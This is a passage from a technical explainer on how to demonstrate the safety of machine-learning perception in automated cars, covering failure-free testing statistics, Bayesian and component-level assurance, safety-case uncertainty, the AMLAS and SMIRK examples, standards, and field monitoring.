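Testing the complete car would avoid most of these assumptions, but it takes far more data. The calculation is the same as for unseen scenario types. To support a failure rate below p per trial with 95 per cent confidence, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 5 per cent, so the number of independent trials without a failure must be

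n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

| Claim to support | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 crash in 10,000 approaches | 30,000 approaches |
| Fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 | 15,000 signs |
| Less than 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of continuous driving for one car. One failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

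Software engineers recognised this problem long before automated cars. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that must have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ of failing in a ten-hour mission. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

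Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults become rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli analyse an earlier experiment in which testers removed six bugs from a program, which reduced its failure probability to about 0.0008 per input. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

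Butler and Finelli found that testing can be feasible for a system that acts rarely if each test is quick. If the system received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to test. A car's emergency braking also acts rarely, so a simulator could in principle run years' worth of emergencies in a short time, if it reproduces the detector's real failures.

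Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the limit as a prediction. Suppose a system has run for a time t₀ without failure, and the assessor has no other knowledge of it. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and about a 9 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000.

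A good development process adds only limited confidence. If a company has used the same method on n projects and all of them succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the next one will succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86 per cent after five successes. This assumes that nothing was known about the method beforehand and that the projects are all alike, which they consider optimistic.

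*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. It concludes that this would take the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years, so test driving alone can't provide enough evidence. The lower end of that range has since come within reach. Showing a death rate no higher than that of American drivers in 2013 takes about 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by 2026. But Waymo drove those miles with paying passengers and changing software, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked how to demonstrate safety before release.

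### Use what is already known before the test

The 3/p rule doesn't use what the developer knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by starting with a probability distribution for the failure rate and updating it with the test results. But when failures are very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting distribution, and a convenient choice can make the system look safer than the evidence justifies.

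Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this danger. The assessor states only what they can justify, for example 90 per cent confidence that the car meets a certain safety goal. The method then considers every starting distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. For a test without failures, their result is approximately

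n = ln[ (c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − θ)/θ) ] / (p − ε)

Here n is the number of miles, p is the failure rate to be demonstrated, and c is the required confidence. ε is the stricter goal, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before the test, that the car meets it.

Zhao and colleagues take the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as p and a rate a hundred times lower as ε. With c = 95 per cent, the method gives these distances without a death:

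| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| RAND's method, which uses no prior confidence | 275 million |

The result also depends heavily on θ. If the assessor starts with 95 per cent confidence, the required distance is zero, because the conclusion has already been assumed. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ partly on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. If a car relies on learned perception for every emergency, it's hard to see what would justify 90 per cent confidence that it is a hundred times safer than a human driver.

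Deaths during the test greatly increase the distance required. To support a claim that the death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles. At that death rate, one would expect about 43 deaths over that distance. With 43 deaths, the conservative method requires about 79 billion miles, even with θ at 90 per cent.

A software update also weakens the earlier evidence. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident, the new version needs about 170 million miles. This is more than the old version needed, because the assessor no longer has direct grounds for believing the car meets the stricter goal.

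In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that test records that note each failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when used cautiously. Their example is a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A log without failure types would show only four failures, and would look the same if the monitor had missed four dangers.

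Developers also need to know how many of the situations were dangerous. If only 100 of the 50,000 decisions in this example required an intervention, the monitor missed 2 per cent of the dangers, although its overall failure rate was 0.008 per cent. Dangerous situations are hard to count because an intervention changes what happens next. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the log does not show whether braking was necessary. Developers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their statistics leave out the uncertainty in that reconstruction.

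### Test the parts and combine the results

ISCaP needs less testing because it measures frequent events, such as a miss in one frame, instead of rare crashes. It derived a limit of about one crash in 10,000 approaches from 1,546 labelled frames. Showing the same limit directly would take at least 30,000 approaches without a crash.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) applies a similar approach to an automated braking example, combining separate statistics for the perception system and for the operational design domain. It distinguishes sufficient conditions, which prove the car safe if its components meet them, from necessary ones, which prove it unsafe if a component fails them. Developers can save money by rejecting a detector that fails a necessary condition, before they build it into a car. Salay and colleagues point out that the example is idealised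 and leaves out environmental conditions that affect perception.

Littlewood and Strigini had already identified the main weakness of calculating a system's reliability from its parts. Engineers usually derive the reliability model from the system's design, so the model can leave out mistakes in that design. In the stopped-car example, most of the reduction in required testing comes from assuming that misses are independent. If they aren't, the 1,546 frames provide much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

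Component tests are still better for finding where the risk lies. A test drive without crashes would not have shown that crowded scenes needed more data. Developers can use ISCaP to direct their testing, then check its most important assumptions on complete approaches. Checking a limit of one crash in 10,000 approaches takes 30,000 staged or recorded approaches, which is expensive but possible. A limit of one in a billion would take three billion, which is too many to stage or record.

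### Does Czarnecki's doubt from 2019 still hold?

Czarnecki doubted that anyone could assure machine learning to the 10⁻⁹ limit he set for detecting an obstructed lane. Waymo's robotaxis have now driven 200 million miles, or 10 million hours at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour. Even with no relevant failures, that much driving would support an upper bound of only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. If Czarnecki's limit is read as a rate per hour, demonstrating it would take 300 times as much driving.

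The mileage is also weak evidence about learned perception alone, because Waymo's checking layer may have caught some perception errors. More direct evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Dario and colleagues' runway monitors missed most of the detector's errors, and Tesla's software often failed to detect glare or dust in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

Czarnecki's doubt therefore still holds for a limit of 10⁻⁹, but many claims about a complete car are less demanding. Showing that a car causes injury crashes less often than Weast's human rate of one per 50,000 hours takes about 150,000 hours of driving without such a crash, or 3 million miles at 20 miles an hour. A large fleet can drive that far between major software updates.

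## Judge the argument and keep it valid after release

An assessor of a finished safety case has to judge the argument as well as the car. The argument can be weak even if the car is safe, and it can look complete only because nobody noticed what it leaves out. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd use the term "assurance uncertainty" for doubt about the argument. They trace it to the difference between the failure rate that developers estimate from tests and the rate that occurs on the road. Statistics can account for part of that difference. For the rest, the assessor has to judge assumptions, such as the assumption that the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive.

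### Context, evidence and inference

Doubt can enter an argument through its context (what the developers assume about the car and its surroundings), its evidence (test results, analyses and reviews) or its inference (the step from the evidence to the claim). Burton and Herd apply this to a pedestrian detector with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs:

- **Context.** Developers can specify what is unfamiliar only if they have defined what is familiar, and nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian.
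- **Evidence.** Unfamiliar inputs are rare and poorly defined, so the examples used to test the monitor may not resemble those it will meet.
- **Inference.** Even a monitor that works may hardly reduce the failure rate if most failures occur on familiar inputs.

In Dario and colleagues' runway study, a monitor for unusual images caught errors barely better than chance. So even if the monitor recognises unusual images well, we cannot infer that it makes landing safer.

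The severity of the doubt matters too. Burton and Herd use a scale that runs from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. Doubt is mild if the assessor has enough information for a precise judgement, such as a miss rate of 5 per cent with a confidence interval of 4 to 6 per cent. It is severe if only a partial or subjective judgement is possible, for example that the test images are probably typical of British winters. Ignorance means there is no basis for a judgement, as with a hazard nobody has thought of. One safety case can contain all of these, and a narrow interval around the miss rate provides little assurance if the doubt about the test images is severe.

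A test set can also fail to reveal a particular fault. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the CityPersons street scenes. They identified parts of the network that responded to the lower half of a pedestrian's body in 80 to 85 per cent of cases. When they masked that half, the figure fell to between 5 and 25 per cent.

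If most people in the test set have visible legs, such a network could score well while relying too much on legs. Activity inside a network is only a hint, so developers would still have to count how often it misses people whose legs are hidden. But the experiment suggests a good question for an assessor to ask about any test score: what faults could the test have found?

### Claims an assessor can try to defeat

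The table applies this kind of review to the seven sources of perceptual uncertainty. The last column gives the part of the doubt that developers can quantify.

| Source | Claim | Usual evidence | What would defeat the claim | Can the doubt be a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Concept | The definition includes everyone the car must avoid | Written rules, rulings on hard cases, expert review | A road user whom the rules exclude | Only for disagreement between labellers |
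| F2 Coverage | The data contain the situations of use | Coverage table, Good–Turing estimate | Frequent new kinds of hazardous encounter | Partly; it depends on the chosen categories |
| F3 Scene | The network meets its requirement in all permitted conditions | Sensitivity studies | An untested combination, such as darkness and reflective clothing | Yes, for tested conditions |
| F4 Sensors | The sensors supply enough information | Range calculations, calibration checks | An unnoticed tilt or a dirty lens | Mostly |
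| F5 Labels | Wrong labels do not hide too many misses | Separate second labelling, audits of whole images | Unlabelled pedestrians whom the network also misses | Yes |
| F6 Model | The network misses few enough pedestrians | Tests on data kept out of training | Misses that come in long runs | Yes, for conditions like those tested |
| F7 Operation | Use matches development | Monitors, field records, tests on the car's own computer | A new camera, or a city with different streets | For gradual change, but hardly for single surprises |

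For F1, a broader concept than "pedestrian" would remove much of the doubt. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not, so that the argument no longer depends on a complete definition of a pedestrian. Predicting where people will walk would still require finer classes.

### Put belief and doubt into numbers

Some researchers want to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. One method, subjective logic, expresses an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to one: belief b that the claim is true, disbelief d, and uncertainty u, which is the share committed to neither. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it,

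b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional starting weight that keeps a few observations from producing near-certainty. Suppose a network detects the person in all three test images of wheelchair users at night. The measured detection rate is 100 per cent, but belief is only 0.6 and uncertainty is 0.4. With 300 detections in 300 images, belief rises to 0.993 and uncertainty falls to 0.007.

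In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, the same two researchers, Herd and Burton (2024), tried this on a traffic-sign network. They chose construction-site signs because a car that drives itself on the motorway may have to hand control back to the driver at a construction site. The network recognised 470 of 480 signs, or 98 per cent, which gives a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. They report a 95 per cent interval of 95.6 to 99.1 per cent for the true rate. Recalculating gives a 95 per cent interval of about 96.2 to 98.9 per cent, and the reported range is closer to a 99 per cent interval.

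They then reduced their trust in this result because of other weaknesses. If t is the belief that the evidence is trustworthy, the new opinion is

b′ = t·b, d′ = t·d, u′ = 1 − t·(b + d)

Any amount taken from belief and disbelief is added to uncertainty. For t, Herd and Burton first used a score for how well the network's stated probabilities matched the outcomes, which reduced the lower limit of the interval to 94 per cent. Next they assumed different values for how completely the test data covered the operational design domain. The lower limit was 91 per cent with 99 per cent coverage and 70 per cent with 90 per cent coverage. They conclude that a single figure makes a network look better than the evidence justifies, and that a safety case should put the recognition rate at 94 per cent at most.

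The general warning is sound, but the numbers are hard to defend. A network with poorly calibrated probabilities may miss more signs, but Herd and Burton's count of ten misses already includes those. Discounting the result again has about the same effect as throwing away more than half of the test images.

The result for coverage is stranger, with a calculated lower limit of 70 per cent. If the untested situations made up a tenth of all encounters and the network failed in every one, it would still recognise about 88 per cent of signs overall. Sampling error explains only a few points of the difference. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still have to check how well the method reflects real statistical uncertainty. Their example also covers only one network and one class of sign, and they assumed the coverage figures instead of measuring them.

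### Search for defeaters

Burton and Herd point out that any overall confidence score depends on reliable values for each part of the argument, which people often have to supply by judgement. The score also depends on the rule for combining those values.

Some proposals for safety arguments use Dempster's rule, which comes from a mathematical theory of evidence. Suppose two assessors investigate why a detector failed. One is 99 per cent sure that the camera was at fault and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the labels. The other is 99 per cent sure that the training program was at fault and also gives 1 per cent to the labels. The rule discards everything on which they conflict and assigns 100 per cent to the labels, although both assessors thought this cause very unlikely.

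Herd and Burton cite the defence that the rule is correct for certain situations but people have applied it to others. That may be right, but an assessor would then have to choose a suitable rule for every step of an argument, and the choice could affect the total more than the evidence does.

The alternative is to search for defeaters, which are statements that would undermine a claim if true, such as "the labellers overlooked the same pedestrians as the network". The developers list the defeaters for each claim and try to rule them out. For this example, they have people search whole images again.

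In one version of this method, confidence is the number of eliminated defeaters out of the total, such as 3 out of 5. Herd and Burton stress that this does not mean 60 per cent confidence. Either of the two remaining defeaters might be fatal to the argument. A developer could also raise the score to 13 out of 15 by adding ten trivial defeaters and eliminating them. The assessor therefore learns more from reading the remaining defeaters than from the score.

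Numbers are still the best way to express sampling error or disagreement between labellers. For doubts such as whether the list of hazards is complete, it is more honest to write down a defeater than to invent a percentage, because someone can investigate the defeater.

### What the standards ask for

An assessor cannot rely on a standard to settle how many pedestrians a network may miss. The most detailed public method for assuring the safety of machine learning is AMLAS, from the University of York, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. It has six stages: defining the component's role and safety requirements, translating these into requirements on the model, and gathering evidence about the data, the training, the tests and the deployment. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument.

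Under AMLAS, developers derive the thresholds from the hazards of their own system. In the worked example, a car's stop-sign detector must find the sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. It may report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 per cent of frames. Paterson and colleagues translate all three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

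A search for defeaters would expose a flaw in this translation. A detector that finds 90 per cent of signs, with accurate boxes and no false alarms, has an average precision of 0.90. That meets the translated requirement, but the original required finding 95 per cent of signs. Paterson and colleagues do require developers to show that the number satisfies the original requirements, and they list defining precise safety metrics as an open question. Testing the three original requirements directly would be simpler.

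Other documents leave the number open as well:

- **ISO/PAS 8800**, the car industry's specification for safety and artificial intelligence, appeared in December 2024. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compare it with eight other standards and laws and find that it gives the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. It recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness testing.
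- **UL 4600**, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case with a rigorous justification of its claims. It lists topics that the case must address but sets no pass mark for perception.
- **Aviation guidance** limits the probability of a failure according to its severity, and developers have to derive the limit for each image, as Pai did for airport signs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, in its second issue of 2024, asks applicants for evidence about data, training and testing but prescribes no general miss rate.

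A universal threshold would make little sense, because a miss rate that is tolerable in a system that only warns a pilot could be far too high in one that brakes a car. But without a universal threshold, developers may be tempted to copy a number from an example.

### SMIRK, a safety case that outsiders can check

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. Radar detects objects less than four seconds from a collision. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an autoencoder rejects images unlike the training data. The domain is deliberately limited to an empty country road in clear daylight, a speed of up to 70 kilometres an hour, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

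One requirement for SMIRK was to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in trials that it worked for SMIRK. They did not derive it from an acceptable rate of injuries, so meeting it does not show that the risk is acceptable.

Another requirement allowed false detections in at most 0.1 per cent of images. The network alone produced them in 0.42 per cent of the developers' own test images. Adding the autoencoder reduced this to 0.012 per cent but made the system miss 20 more pedestrians in about 100,000 images.

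The code, the data and detailed results are public, so outsiders can check far more than they usually can. The following points come from recalculating the published counts:

- The reported detection rate of 95.9 per cent is too low. It divides the detections by all images within 80 metres, including about 4,000 without a pedestrian. Among images that do contain one, the network found 99.8 per cent.
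- The misses come in runs. In 0.24 per cent of sequences of five images, the network missed the pedestrian more than once. If misses were independent, this would happen roughly 80 times less often. SMIRK still met its requirement for such sequences, but the result confirms that nobody should multiply miss rates from successive images.
- The test is smaller than it looks. Its 135,139 images of pedestrians show only two simulated people, in 1,232 scenarios.

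Recalculation cannot show how SMIRK would perform on a real road. In this test, it had to ignore cones and spheres, whereas a real car would meet dogs, road signs and posters. Borg and colleagues warn that simulation particularly limits the value of such negative examples, and state that SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle.

The review was also limited because the inspectors came from the co-authors' own organisations. They carried out two formal inspections, which covered the system requirements and the data specification. However, they examined the documents separately before comparing notes, so Borg and colleagues could apply a method biologists use for counting animals to estimate how much work remained.

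An assessor can use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many defeaters have been missed. Suppose one person finds 20 defeaters and another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's list. If the second person also found half of all defeaters, there are 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different defeaters, so about five are still missing. The estimate is too low if some defeaters are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, which is likely when both people have the same training.

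### Criticisms of safety cases

Critics argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe will mostly look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had already assumed the aircraft was safe.

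One response is to hire someone to argue against the safety case. Herd and Burton describe a method that makes this part of the assessment by asking reviewers to judge the insufficiency of each part of an argument as well as its sufficiency. This works only if the sceptical reviewer has the time, data and independence to find flaws. The SMIRK inspections lacked that independence, and the borrowed 93 per cent figure remained in the requirements.

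Another criticism is that developers can adjust the threshold or the test until the system passes. Setting and dating the threshold in advance helps prevent this, but repeated testing causes a less obvious form of the same problem. AMLAS requires a separate set of verification data that must not influence training. If a network fails on these data, the developers may retrain it and try again. If an inadequate network has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, ten independent attempts give a 40 per cent chance of at least one pass. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the developers tested on the final data, and require fresh data after several failures.

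The third complaint is that safety cases produce paperwork instead of safety. AMLAS prescribes 34 documents, datasets and results, and SMIRK needed all of them even though it only had to handle one pedestrian on an empty road. Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about the Nimrod safety case, which had become an exercise in completing documents.

The defence of safety cases is that a written argument exposes its assumptions, so other people can challenge them. For example, readers can trace the 93 per cent figure only because Borg and colleagues recorded where it came from. To find out whether a safety case is more than paperwork, an assessor can ask the developer what changed because of it, such as a stricter requirement, an excluded road or a delayed release. If nothing changed, either the design was excellent from the start or nobody used the argument to test it.

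### Tie field records to the claims

A safety case describes a particular version of a system in particular conditions, and both change. UL 4600 therefore calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. The indicators below are examples for the seven claims in the earlier table.

| Source | What to record in use | When to act |
|---|---|---|
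| F1 | People whose class keeps changing | The car responds unsafely to someone the rules do not cover |
| F2 | New kinds of hazardous encounter | They occur more often than the safety case estimated |
| F3 | Distance at first detection, by light and weather | The car could no longer stop in that distance |
| F4 | Camera alignment and dirt | Values leave the range that the developers tested |
| F5 | Errors found when auditing newly labelled recordings | The error rate exceeds the one assumed in the tests |
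| F6 | Misses revealed by other sensors, later images or drivers | There are too many to be chance |
| F7 | Share of images that the monitor flags | It rises after an update or a move to a new city |

Developers should decide before release how many misses would make them withdraw their claim. Suppose they claim that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. Over 20,000 signs, it should then miss fewer than four on average. If the claim is true and misses of different signs are independent, the chance of ten or more is below 1 per cent, so ten is a reasonable trigger for withdrawing the claim. A lower trigger would expose a false claim sooner but cause more needless withdrawals.

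The count is useful only if the developers find out about the misses. A car's log may show no misses, because the software cannot flag a pedestrian it has not detected. But it detects many of these pedestrians later, as the car approaches. If the software first reports a pedestrian at 12 metres on a straight, open road, the developers can go back through the recording and see when it should have detected them. They also need to audit a random sample of recordings, because this method will not reveal someone the software never detects.

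Paterson and colleagues distinguish monitoring the component's performance during use from watching for wider changes that make the requirements unsuitable. In their example, hospitals began to use a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer, and users then found a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The tool could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. A monitor that only compared diagnoses would have counted this as a success.

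### Retest after every change

Retraining can fix one weakness and create another. Suppose the old network misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 80. If the old network had found 50 of those 80, the update fixed 70 misses and introduced 50 new ones. If many of those 50 are wheelchair users, the update has shifted risk to them even though the overall miss rate fell. Burton and Herd ask developers to show that improving one property does not unacceptably worsen another. Showing this requires running both versions on the same images and examining each new miss.

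Recordings of field failures make good training examples, but developers can't then use the same recordings to show that they have fixed the problem. They have to keep some back for testing or stage similar scenes. They also have to test the version that the car will run. Paterson and colleagues describe how engineers may have to store a network's values less precisely to fit the network onto a car's computer. This can make the network less accurate, so the engineers rerun the verification tests on that hardware.

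### When the road contradicts the claim

Burton and Herd accept that if field evidence contradicts a safety case, the developer may have to withdraw the system or restrict its use until there is a convincing new argument. The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) shows why the developer should decide beforehand what evidence would trigger these measures.

In the crashes that the regulator NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's software for detecting poor camera images recognised glare or dust too late or not at all. These crashes contradict a claim that the software always recognises such conditions in time, but not a claim that it does so in, say, 99.9 per cent of cases. To test the second claim, the regulator would need to know how often the cars met such conditions and how often the software failed to recognise them in time.

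Twenty-one months after Tesla began to develop an update, NHTSA still did not know which cars had it. If a limit on late warnings had been agreed before release, Tesla could have switched the system off in glare and dust as soon as late warnings exceeded the limit, and restored it once an update had passed tests in those conditions. The car would have needed to recognise glare and dust, so Tesla might have had to switch the system off for whole times of day or stretches of road.
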